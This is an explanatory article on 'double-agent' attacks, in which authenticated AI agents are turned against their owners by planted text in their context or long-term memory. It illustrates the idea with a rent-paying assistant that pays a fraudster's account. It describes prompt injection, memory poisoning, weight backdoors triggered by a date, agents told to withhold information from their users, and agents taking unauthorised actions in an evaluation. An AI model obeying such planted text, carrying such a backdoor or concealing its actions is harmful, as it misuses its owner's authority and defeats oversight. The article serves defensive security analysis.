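# Double-agent attacks: how authenticated AI agents are turned against their owners through poisoned context or memory

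## How an AI agent gets its identity, its permissions and its memory

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, pay bills, delete files and run code, as well as write. It acts for an owner, who may be a person or an organisation, and uses that owner's permissions. Double-agent attacks turn an agent against its owner while all of its parts keep working, so they are hard to understand without knowing how those parts normally work.

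Suppose an assistant has access to its owner's email and bank account, and at the start of each month the owner asks it to pay the rent. Consumers can already get assistants like this. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) reports that Meta released one in September 2026 that sends emails and makes payments through other apps. *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Google followed in November with a Task mode for its Gemini assistant. Task mode uses the owner's emails, passwords, files and payment cards, and it pays with digital tokens under a spending cap that the owner can set in advance.

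### One rent payment

The owner types a request to pay this month's rent. A language model only generates text and cannot contact a bank by itself, so the company running the service connects it to an ordinary program. That program receives the request and gathers everything the model should read before its next step: the company's standing instructions, a list of tools with notes on how to call them, some stored notes about the owner, and the new message. Together, this text is called the context.

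A model can send its reply to a tool instead of the owner. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the model calls a tool by writing a message with the tool's name in the recipient field. The program runs the tool, adds whatever the tool returns to the conversation as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

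To pay the rent, the model first calls the email tool to look up the landlord's latest message, which gives the amount, $1,400, and the account to pay. On its next run, the model writes a call to the payment tool with that amount and account number. The program then attaches a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system, to the request it sends to the bank. The bank checks the request, moves the money and returns a confirmation number, which the program also adds to the context. The model then tells the owner that the rent has been sent. The owner never typed the account number because it came from the landlord's email, and saving the owner such lookups is most of what the assistant is for.

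Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress the cycle into one line:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p$ is the owner's request, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of the actions so far and what each one returned, and $M_t$ is the agent's memory. The model samples its next action, $a_t$, based on these. Just before the payment, $p$ is the one-line request, $Tr_{t-1}$ contains the email search and the landlord's message, and $M_t$ contains whatever the agent has kept from earlier months. The wavy sign means the action is sampled, so the same context can lead to a different call on another run. The formula leaves out the credential because the program adds it after the model has chosen an action.

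### What the bank checks

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorisation means checking whether that party may do what it asks. When an AI assistant asks a bank to pay a customer's rent, the bank authenticates the request by establishing that it comes from that assistant, acting for that customer. It authorises the payment by looking up what the customer has allowed, such as reading the balance and paying out up to $2,000 a month.

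The bank has to authenticate two parties, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. The bank has to know that the software is the assistant it appears to be, and that the customer is real and means to grant these particular permissions. Consumer services usually record that intention through OAuth, the standard behind the screens on which people allow one app to use their account with another. The customer logs in at the bank, sees which permissions the assistant is requesting and approves them. The bank then issues the assistant a token, so the assistant never needs the password.

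A token can represent the owner in two ways. Under impersonation, the agent presents the owner's own token, and the bank cannot tell the agent's requests from the owner's. South reports that logs today often don't distinguish between the two, so nobody can later work out which of them made a payment. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts with authority granted by the owner, and the token identifies both. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token signed by the user links them and specifies what the agent is authorized to do and when that authority ends. The bank would accept the rent payment only after confirming that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a properly registered agent.

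Existing standards suit agents poorly in some respects. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that delegation takes a single step, from one client to one server. A rent assistant fits the first assumption poorly when it runs on a standing instruction while its owner sleeps, and the second when it passes the payment on to another agent. As a result, developers who use OAuth unmodified tend to replay the user's token or use a fixed key with very broad access. One remedy is to keep the credential in a vault that gives callers only a handle, a reference that stands in for the credential. The assistant can then request a payment through "the bank connection" without the key ever entering its context.

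The token should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. An agent that pays rent, for example, would be able to read email but not delete it, and to make payments up to a cap. In *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents*, Sakhnov calls for agents' access at Microsoft to be limited in scope and time, and for administrators to be able to revoke it at once. Microsoft's identity system for agents starts each one with no permissions.

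Restricting an agent's permissions is hard because people want agents for tasks they have not fully specified. If an owner allowed payments only to the landlord's present account, the assistant could not pay the rent after the landlord changed banks, or pay a plumber's bill. South sees a conflict between approving a flexible agent's actions in advance and keeping to least privilege. Asking the owner each time is also a problem, because people who face a stream of approval requests start to approve by reflex.

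South recommends enforcing all permissions outside the agent. One component intercepts each request, and another checks it against the policy and permits or denies it. The model controls neither step. The rent payment goes through because the token is valid, the amount is under the cap and the money leaves the right account.

### One text from many writers

When the assistant makes a single rent payment, its context contains text from several parties. The operator, which is the company that builds and runs the service, wrote the standing instructions. OpenAI calls this party the developer. The owner wrote the request. If a couple or a team at work shares the assistant, there are other users as well, perhaps with different permissions. South notes that no widely used protocol yet handles an agent that several people share. The landlord is an outsider who has no account on the service and no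 authority to direct the assistant, but the agent still reads the landlord's email. The company that trained the model is also involved.

Model makers try to teach their models whose words count as instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which guides the training of Anthropic's models, calls Anthropic, operators and users "principals", meaning that the model should give weight to their instructions. The model should also consider the interests of third parties, but this does not make them principals. OpenAI makes the ranking more explicit. The application labels each message in a conversation with a role, which the model cannot choose. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's messages, then the user's. Tool results and text quoted inside any message have no authority by default. The landlord's email arrives as a tool result, so it is information about the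 rent and has no authority by itself to instruct the assistant.

OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but concedes that its production models do not yet fully live up to the document. Nothing in a language model's design enforces it. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. The role labels are more tokens in the same sequence. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe the result as a single flattened sequence in which no structural feature separates instructions from data. An online payment form, by contrast, has separate boxes for the account number and the reference, and the bank's software will never treat what a person types in the reference box as an account number. The model's context has no such boxes, so the model has to work out from the labels, the wording and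 its training which sentences are requests and which are material to work on.

It would be hard to build a useful assistant that strictly separated instructions from content. In two of South's examples, an owner forwards a long email thread and asks the agent to deal with it, or uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken command. In such cases part of the instruction is in the document. OpenAI's rules let a user delegate authority to content that would otherwise have none, for instance by asking the assistant to do what the landlord's email requests about the meter reading. An outsider's text therefore has to be able to influence what the agent does, within limits that the model itself must judge.

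Siu and colleagues sort the same material by origin, separating authenticated sources, such as a logged-in user or a system process, from unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and external files. A permission graph records which resources each source may access, much as an operating system records who may open each file. The graph can determine whether the assistant may use the bank account, but the model's output does not show which sentences in its context led it to do so. Siu and colleagues treat finding that out as a separate problem.

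### What the agent keeps

An agent loses its context when a session ends. To know next month who the landlord is, it needs long-term memory, which consists of records it keeps between sessions and reads again later. Dash and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the owner or the world, such as the date the rent is due and the landlord's account number. Experience memory holds past actions and their results, for example that the bank rejected October's payment because the reference was missing, and that adding the flat number fixed it. Procedural memory holds reusable steps, such as finding the landlord's email, comparing the amount with last month's, paying and filing the receipt. Procedures affect behaviour most directly, since the agent loads them and carries them out. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides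 memory a little differently and counts "working memory", the workspace for a single task, as a separate kind.

An agent seldom stores its sessions word for word. Hu and colleagues describe a cycle of three stages: formation, in which the system picks out what may be useful later; evolution, in which it merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards what has little value; and retrieval. A year of rent confirmations might shrink to a single line with the amount, the date and the account. The system draws on everything that passed through the context, so a note can be based on an outsider's text as easily as on the owner's.

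A stored note affects an agent only once it is loaded into the context, either automatically or on demand. OpenClaw, an agent program that keeps its memory in plain text files on disk, uses both methods, according to its *Memory overview*. It loads a file of preferences and a file of lasting facts and decisions at the start of a session, and loads daily notes from today and yesterday when the owner opens a fresh session. To retrieve older notes, the model has to call a search tool, which matches by meaning as well as by keyword. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a similar split in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the instructions that the owner wrote and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that the model wrote for itself. It loads longer procedures from separate files only when a task needs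 them.

If the landlord's account number is in a file that loads automatically, the model reads it in every session, even when the task has nothing to do with rent. If it is in a note from March, the model reads it only when a search retrieves the note, which depends on how the request is worded and whether the model searches at all. Some systems retrieve notes once, when the task begins, and others keep retrieving them as it goes on.

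Both makers warn against relying on memory as a control. Anthropic says Claude treats its memory files "as context, not enforced configuration", and OpenClaw's documentation directs owners to approval settings and sandboxing when they need a firm limit. If an assistant's memory includes a note that it must ask before paying more than $2,000, the model will probably follow it, but a $2,000 limit set at the bank would block a larger payment even if the model didn't.

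### When the context fills up

A model can read only so much text at once, and long sessions can exceed that limit. The usual solution is compaction, in which a model summarizes the older part of the conversation and the summary replaces it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives another reason for compaction, which is that a model's responses get worse as a conversation grows. The operator's program can request the summary at any point, or the service can produce one when the text reaches a set length.

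OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes the process in detail. By default, compaction starts no later than when the conversation fills three quarters of the available context window. Before it starts, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the model to save anything important to long-term memory. A model then summarises the older messages, while the recent ones stay unchanged. The summarising model receives only the beginning and end of each long tool result, 2,000 characters in all, so details from the middle can be lost. The next compaction starts from the previous summary, not from the original messages. The full history remains on disk, but the model no longer sees it unless something retrieves it.

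Suppose the owner and the assistant have spent three weeks in one session dealing with the rent, a broken boiler and a dispute over the deposit. Before compaction, the model could read the landlord's full email, labelled as a tool result. Afterwards, it may see only one line, written by the summariser, stating what the rent is and where to send it. OpenClaw saves the summary in the session's transcript, where the owner can read that line. The owner cannot do this with the server-side version in OpenAI's *Compaction*, because it replaces the older conversation with an encrypted item that OpenAI does not intend people to read.

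## What counts as a double-agent attack

The assistant takes the landlord's account number from text that an outsider can write. Suppose a stranger sends a message that looks like the landlord's and names a different account. When the owner next asks the assistant to pay the rent as usual, it uses the account in the newest message and sends $1,400 to the stranger. The token was valid, the amount was under the cap, and the model and the program around it worked as they do every month.

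People in computer security have started to call an assistant in this position a double agent, but they also use the term for several other things.

### How people use the term

The security writer Bruce Schneier uses "double agent" for a different threat, one that comes from the vendor. In Schneier on Security's *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (2023), he describes online services as "double agents, secretly working for their corporate owners", and expects AI assistants to go the same way. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel had paid the AI company. His *AI and Trust* (2025), on the same site, uses the phrase in the same sense.

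In *Double Agents* (Katchinskiy and Kestenberg, 2025), the threat comes from outside attackers instead of the vendor. In this conference talk, two Microsoft researchers showed how attackers compromise organisations' AI agents to reach the organisations' data. Four months later, in November 2025, Charlie Bell, the executive in charge of security at Microsoft, used the phrase in the title of a blog post, *Beware of double agents*. Bell mainly worries that attackers will manipulate agents with broad privileges into misusing their access. He calls this the "Confused Deputy" problem, an older name for a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. But he also writes about mismanaged agents and "shadow agents", which run without approval or without anyone responsible for them, and he never says exactly which of these are the double agents.

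Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a 2026 report for business leaders, is just as broad. It warns of agents that are unmanaged, hold the wrong permissions or take in manipulative input. Only the last of these involves an attack, while the other two make an attack easier or its effects worse. TechRadar's headline, *Shadow AI 'double agents' are outpacing security visibility*, drops that distinction. Microsoft also sells governance tools for the wider problem. According to CRN's *Microsoft Security’s Vasu Jakkal*, Jakkal, then a corporate vice president at the company, urged its partners to adopt these tools against both double agents and shadow AI. This may be one reason for the broad usage, though it doesn't make that usage wrong.

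Others use the term much more narrowly. In an interview with Cyber Magazine (2026), Jakkal herself equated double agents with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model follow the attacker instead of its owner. In the blog post *Double Agent AI*, the consultant Ratashak proposes the name for agents that a third party has taken over in this way. The AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire* (2026) demonstrates such a takeover on programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that check other people's code for security flaws. Text in that code turned the agents against their users. The attack did not involve long-term memory.

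*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's abilities more precisely. The attacker can send messages to a personal assistant, influence web pages and other outside content it reads, affect what its tools return, and tamper with its memory through these channels. The attacker can't see the model's weights or its standing instructions, and knows only what an outsider could learn, such as published tool descriptions.

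The term has another meaning in cloud security, where a "service agent" is an account that Google manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's resources. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, found that users with few privileges could take over such accounts on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how researchers at a security company deployed a malicious AI agent on the same platform and used it to extract a service agent's credentials, which let them read all the data in the project's storage. Neither attack depended on manipulating a model's input.

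### Five conditions

A definition that covers the rent theft and leaves out its neighbours needs five conditions:

1. The credential is genuine.
2. The attacker neither holds the credential nor changes the agent's code or model weights.
3. Planted text, meaning text that an attacker places where the agent will read it, reaches the agent's context or long-term memory.
4. That text causes the action.
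5. The action lies within the agent's permissions but outside what the owner wanted.

The stranger's email meets all five. The bank issued the token to the assistant, and the stranger never saw it. The stranger only sent a message, which the assistant read and acted on. The bank allowed payments of that size to any account, and the owner wanted the money to reach the landlord. If the bank had allowed payments only to the landlord's existing account, it would have refused this one.

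The email gives a false account number, and the assistant uses it while doing what the owner asked. The email contains no order to disobey the owner. Attackers can therefore plant lies as well as instructions, and the same lie might have fooled a human assistant.

Causation needs more care, because a model samples its actions and may do something odd on any run. Let $f$ be the model, $C$ everything in its context, $x$ the planted text and $a$ the harmful action. The text causes the action if

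$$P_f(a \mid C) \gg P_f(a \mid C \setminus x)$$

which means that the action is far more likely with the text in the context than without it. Taking the text out includes taking out any note or summary that a model made from it. Without the stranger's email, the assistant would have found the landlord's last real message and paid the usual account.

Several of the usages above fall outside this definition. The vendors Schneier describes control their products' code and weights. Unit 42's researchers wrote the agent's code and obtained the credentials. An unapproved agent that nobody has attacked is a risk, but it has read no planted text.

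Wang and colleagues also rule out changes to the agent's code, the model's weights and the computer it runs on. They exclude attackers who directly rewrite the standing instructions, too. The five conditions are looser on this point, because standing instructions are text in the context like any other. An attacker who slipped a sentence into them without touching the program could meet all five.

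### Cases near the edge

Suppose the landlord changes banks in June and tells the owner by phone. The owner forgets to tell the assistant, and in July it pays the old account because a note in its memory lists that account. The token is valid, stored text caused the payment, and the owner didn't want it. But nobody planted the note, so this is an honest mistake. The bank statement could look the same after an attack, so someone would have to find out where the note came from to tell the two apart.

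If an owner orders something harmful, such as emptying a joint account before a divorce, this isn't a double-agent attack, because the assistant is doing what its owner wants and the victim is somebody else. The same applies if a fraudster phones the owner and talks them into typing in the new account number themselves, since the assistant is still following its owner's instructions. But if both spouses use the assistant, the definition can't settle the joint account case until someone decides whose wishes count.

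When a company's agent serves the public, the user and the owner are different people. Suppose a letting company's agent answers tenants and can waive late fees, and a tenant writes a message that persuades it to waive a year's worth. This counts as a double-agent attack, even though the tenant is a legitimate user and hid nothing in an email, because she turned the agent against its owner, the company it acts for and whose permissions it uses.

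It is not a double-agent attack when an agent simply tells every visitor whatever it can read. If an ordinary question is enough to get the data, the company has given the agent the wrong access or opened it to the wrong people, and no planted text has diverted it. Katchinskiy and Kestenberg came close to this situation, according to a summary of their talk, when they found companies' customer-facing agents online and extracted internal data from them.

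Owners can extend many agents by installing skills, which are packages of instructions that sometimes include programs. If a program in the package runs at startup and copies the bank token, it is ordinary malicious software, because the attacker's code took the credential without any decision by the model. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a real case in which two tampered releases of a toolkit for building agents stole cloud credentials whenever Python started. A skill can also do damage through its written instructions. If the model reads them and decides to pay the wrong account, all five conditions can hold. One package could contain both a malicious program and malicious instructions, so the test has to apply to each action rather than to the whole package.

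Biased advice is harder to classify. Memory poisoning plants text, or a paraphrase of it, in an assistant's long-term memory so that it influences later sessions. Suppose a poisoned note leads the assistant to recommend a particular removal firm when the owner asks for one. Microsoft would count this as a double-agent attack, since *Cyber Pulse* illustrates the threat with a campaign that used memory poisoning to steer assistants' later answers. Under the five conditions, it is memory poisoning but not yet a double-agent attack, because the agent has used none of its permissions against the owner, who still decides whether to follow the advice. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction, since they look for leaked private data or a forbidden tool call. But if the owner had asked the assistant to book the movers and pay the deposit, the same note would have produced a double-agent attack.

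Finally, a model might misdirect the rent because of an aim it acquired in training. That would be model misalignment, even if it looks like theft, because no planted text caused the payment. Agents can exceed their instructions. For example, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents in a British safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online.

### Backdoors in the weights

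A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Two Microsoft posts from November 2026 describe backdoors that closely resemble double-agent attacks. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units inside a model, can turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent". *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents whose developers unknowingly introduce a backdoor through poisoned training data or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model).

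*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from the first project in which a change of date could trigger the backdoor during a routine task. The agent would then download and run the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had. A rent assistant with such a model might pay the landlord correctly until the first of January and then pay someone else. The bank would see the usual token and a permitted payment that the owner didn't want, as it did with the stranger's email.

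However, the attacker has changed the weights and may not have planted any text, since a date can be the trigger. Call the edited model $f'$. When the trigger is a date, deleting every suspicious email leaves $P_{f'}(a \mid C)$ as high as before. The probability falls only if the original model $f$ replaces $f'$ and is given the same context. When the trigger is a phrase, the attacker still has to get it in front of the agent, perhaps by email. The harmful payment then depends on both the phrase and the edit, and the definition excludes it because of the edit.

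This exclusion arguably matters little to the owner, who loses the same $1,400. Some of the precautions are also the same. Microsoft recommends least privilege, isolation for the code that agents write, and human approval before high-impact tool calls, all of which would limit the harm from planted text.

The attacker needs very different access, though. Anyone can send an email, but editing a model's weights requires access to where the model is built or stored, such as through a compromised account or development pipeline. Pogorelec reports that AI agents can spot suspicious edits when asked to audit the weights, but that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original model. Legitimate retraining changes weights broadly, while these edits make large changes in a few places. Such a comparison would find nothing wrong with an assistant that had read the stranger's email, and clearing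 an assistant's memory would not remove a backdoor from its weights. Microsoft had not seen attackers use its technique when it published the work.

### Where the spy metaphor fails

Intelligence services use the term more strictly. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, a once-secret essay that the CIA approved for release in 1994, defines a double agent as someone who does clandestine work for two services and withholds important information from one of them. The agent usually withholds it knowingly, on the other service's instructions. The essay excludes people who work for themselves, because they are nobody's agents. For the same reason, the metaphor does not cover a model with aims of its own.

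Begoum accepts that a double agent can be unwitting, but calls this kind "an extremely rare bird". Convincing a person that they are serving one side while they damage it takes exceptional skill, but one email may be enough to deceive an AI agent. Nothing in the rent assistant's context showed that it was doing anything other than paying the rent. In the AI Now Institute's demonstration, the agents treated the attacker's program as part of the security review that the user had asked for.

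The metaphor fits better when the planted text also tells the agent not to inform the user, as in an example from Wang and colleagues. An agent that follows this instruction withholds information from one party on the orders of another, much as Begoum describes. Even then, the attacker lacks most of the control that a spy's handler has. Begoum defines control as the ability to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage. The stranger who sent the email has no such leverage, and can change the assistant's behaviour only by sending another message and hoping that the assistant reads it.

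The rent assistant's loyalty also has not changed. Begoum advises intelligence services to test a new double agent with a polygraph, file checks and a search for hidden communication channels, because a spy may be concealing something, but the rent assistant may have nothing to conceal. If the owner asked whether the money had gone to the landlord, it could answer yes and give the stranger's account number as the landlord's.

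## Why identity and access checks pass, and how this differs from a break-in

When the assistant sends $1,400 to the stranger, the bank runs the same checks as in any other month and allows the payment. The checks themselves work properly. An argument with three premises explains why they pass:

1. An access check decides on who is asking, which action they request and which resource it affects.
2. The agent's identity is genuine.
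3. The harmful action is one that the agent may take on that resource.

It follows that the check allows the harmful action.

Such a check is a function $D(i, a, r)$ of identity, action and resource. For the rent, $i$ is the assistant acting for the owner, $a$ is a payment of $1,400 and $r$ is the owner's bank account. All three are the same whether the landlord or the stranger gets the money, so the check returns the same answer. The bank also sees the payee's account number, which does differ, but the owner's policy allows payments to any account, so the number doesn't affect the decision. The bank never sees the stranger's email explaining why the number changed.

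The bank will refuse only if the assistant is allowed to do less, or if the decision is based on more than identity, action and resource. Stronger proof of identity won't make it refuse, because the assistant really is the owner's assistant.

### The compiler and the billing file

Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

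The directory also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to write to BILL directly learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler then wrote over the billing records.

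Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want it there. It could refuse to write debugging output to BILL, but then it would need another rule for every sensitive file added later. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The operating system's rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

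Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to write statistics with Tymshare's authority and debugging output with the user's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" between the two, so that a request to open BILL on the user's authority would fail. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection.

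Hat-switching would be even harder for an AI agent. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they knew where to put the new command. A rent assistant has no separate lines of code for the owner's request and the stranger's email, because the model produces the payment in one step from a context that contains both.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

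Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. File permissions in the Unix operating system work like this. A program asks to open a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails without the program choosing a permission to present. The assistant's access to the bank is similar. The model writes an account number and an amount, and the surrounding program attaches the token to whatever payment the model has written.

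The alternative is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the authority to use it. A program can't make one up and has to receive it from someone who already has it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives the compiler another for the debugging output. The user can't hand over a capability for BILL without having one, so knowing the file's name no longer helps. Hardy's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms, although he had feared that storing them would take up most of the computer's space.

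Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will produce confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and presents capabilities as the remedy. Capabilities would help, because the owner could give the assistant one that only allows payments to the landlord's existing account, making the stranger's number useless. Miller and colleagues also note that access lists usually identify user accounts, whereas capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own authority. The copy of the assistant that summarises newsletters would then have no access to the bank, so text planted in a newsletter could not make that copy pay anyone. When the owner moves out, they can revoke the capability. If the assistant has only ever had a reference to an intermediary that forwards its requests to the bank, the owner can do this by telling the intermediary to stop forwarding them.

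But an assistant that also has to handle a plumber's bill or the landlord's change of bank needs a capability to pay accounts the owner hasn't listed in advance. The model then chooses the account from what it has read, so the attack in the stranger's email works again. The capability doesn't block the payment because it has to allow payments to new accounts.

Hardy's case also differs from the rent theft because the user at Tymshare named a file he had no right to change, while the stranger names his own account, where he has every right to receive money. The stranger abuses the owner's authority over the owner's money, which the owner gave the assistant so that it could pay the rent. Capabilities are therefore less useful against the theft, because they can prove that the assistant may pay but not that the account belongs to the landlord.

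### What a complete check would have to know

Siu and colleagues try to spell out everything that determines whether an agent's action is secure. They propose four properties, which they illustrate with a cooking assistant:

- **Task alignment** means that the user's request is acceptable and the agent keeps to it. An assistant that has to order ingredients breaks this if it puts a frying pan in the basket as well.
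- **Action alignment** means that each single action serves the request. Looking up the user's medical records in order to suggest recipes breaks it, even if the assistant has access to them.
- **Source authorisation** means that the agent takes instructions only from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation** means that information flows only where the permissions allow. One user's grocery budget must not turn up in a reply to another user.

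They combine the properties in a single condition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{secure} \iff\ & o_0 \in O \ \wedge\ H_{Tr} = 1 && \text{(task)}\\
& \wedge\ H_a = 1 && \text{(action)}\\
& \wedge\ \forall s \in L(x):\ s \in S_{auth} \ \vee\ H_a = 1 && \text{(source)}\\
& \wedge\ \forall s \in L(z):\ (s, s') \in R && \text{(isolation)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $o_0$ is what the user asked for and $O$ is the set of acceptable requests. $H_{Tr}$ is 1 if the agent's actions so far serve the request, and $H_a$ is 1 if the next action does. $x$ stands for the texts that worked as instructions for this action, $L$ traces a text back to its sources, and $S_{auth}$ is the set of authenticated sources. $z$ is the content the agent sends to a tool, $s'$ is its destination, and $R$ lists the permitted flows.

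An ordinary access check covers only part of the last line. It checks whether the assistant may use the payment tool, but data isolation also depends on where the request's contents came from. Authentication helps with the source line by establishing who belongs in $S_{auth}$, but it doesn't identify which text led the model to act. Siu and colleagues describe $L$, $H_{Tr}$ and $H_a$ as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate. They consider finding $x$, the text that steered the model, an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

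One of their examples closely resembles the rent theft. A user asks the cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page specifies which payment card to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the order serves the request, because only the user may choose the card. As written, however, their formula would allow it. The action line requires $H_a = 1$, and the source line holds whenever $H_a = 1$, so the source line never blocks anything that the action line allows. They included this exception so that an agent can follow a recipe the user has chosen, but it would also cover an account number in an email.

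The formula's result for the rent theft then depends on $H_a$. A judge who knew who owned the account would set $H_a$ to 0, because paying the stranger doesn't pay the rent. In practice the judge may be another language model that reads the same emails as the assistant, and it could easily conclude that the payment serves the request. A better model might notice that the email looks suspicious, but it still wouldn't know who owned the account.

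Their definition of a confused deputy is also narrower than the usual one. It requires an authenticated user who lacks a permission, and an agent that has it and uses it for that user. Their example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access to the personnel database. Hardy's compiler fits this definition, and so does the letting company's agent that a tenant persuades to waive fees. The rent theft does not, because the authenticated user is the owner, who is allowed to spend the money, and the stranger, who is not, never logs in.

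This difference affects which attacks an access check can stop. Siu and colleagues imagine a malicious document that leaves a false note in an agent's memory that a user called Alice has administrator rights to all databases. The lie fails if the database checks Alice's own permissions when the agent makes a request for her, but works if it checks only the agent's. An access check can't catch a false account number this way, because the owner's permissions don't record which account is the landlord's.

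### Fewer permissions, for less time

Least privilege removes or limits the agent's permission to take the harmful action. The bank's cap of $2,000 a month limits the loss but doesn't prevent the theft. A list of approved payees would prevent it, but would also block payments to new payees. If the assistant doesn't have permission to delete email, an attacker's text can't make it delete the landlord's messages.

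Siu and colleagues cite tests of defences on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that include planted text meant to divert an agent. A filter that restricts the agent's tools cut the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches their goal) by 88 per cent. A detector that looks for prompt injection cut it by 86 per cent, but the agent then completed only 41.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 69 per cent. Marking the boundaries of outside text or repeating the user's request cut it by 28 per cent at most. A tool filter works best when the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't, so it is less suited to stopping the rent theft, which needs only the payment tool.

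Siu and colleagues find the same gap in sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted environment. An agent in a sandbox can still misuse the permissions it has there. A series of steps can also cause harm even when each step is acceptable on its own. In their example, an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later makes the whole repository public. A check that evaluates each request separately would allow both steps.

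Permissions can be limited in time as well as scope. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes a feature that gives an agent only the access it needs for a single task, and only while the task lasts. The agent can never have more authority than the person it works for, which would rule out the salary case above.

This would let the rent assistant pay people only while it was handling a payment. An email that tried to trigger a transfer while the assistant was arranging a boiler repair would fail, and a token copied by a thief would soon expire. But the stranger's email takes effect while the assistant is paying the rent, when the permission has to be active. A false number in long-term memory can stay there until the owner next asks the assistant to pay the rent. How well these measures work depends on how closely the permission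 matches what the owner asked for, and some designs create a new permission from each request.

### Asking the owner

The bank could also ask the owner to confirm each payment, which would add the owner's judgment that the original check lacked. How much this helps depends on what the owner sees. If the assistant writes the question, it may unknowingly repeat the stranger's lie by asking whether to pay $1,400 to the landlord. The owner will probably agree, since that is what they wanted.

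A useful confirmation would draw on information that the attacker couldn't write. The bank could show the account number from its own records, say that the owner has never paid this account, and show where last month's rent went. The owner could then phone the landlord on a number they already had. Companies guard against fake invoices with much the same check, which works only if the phone number doesn't come from the suspicious message.

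People who are asked for approval often start to give it by reflex, so the bank would do better to ask only about new payees. The usual monthly rent would then go through without a request, and the theft would still be caught. This check would miss harmful actions that involve nothing new, such as forwarding a confidential document to a colleague who shouldn't see it.

### Watching the agent as an insider

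A bank or employer could also look for unusual behaviour. In a post for Microsoft, Charlie Bell includes monitoring in what he calls "Agentic Zero Trust". Zero trust is a security approach in which nobody gets access just for being inside the organisation's network. Bell applies it to agents through containment and alignment. Containment means limiting each agent's access to what its role requires and monitoring everything it does, on the assumption that some agents will be compromised. Alignment means using models and instructions that resist attempts to divert the agent from its purpose. Bell also wants every agent to have an ID and a person who answers for it.

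An ID makes it easier to find out afterwards which agent made a payment and whom to ask about it. It doesn't make the payment less likely, because the stranger relies on the assistant being the agent the bank expects. The alignment half of Bell's plan addresses the attack more directly, but it works only if the model recognises a deceptive email. When the model doesn't, the containment half has to stop the payment.

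In October 2026 Microsoft took this further. Its chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat models as they treat insiders, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He does not assume that models are malicious. He wants controls outside the model, records that nobody can alter, and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task. Nine days later Abdo (2026) announced new products along these lines in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*.

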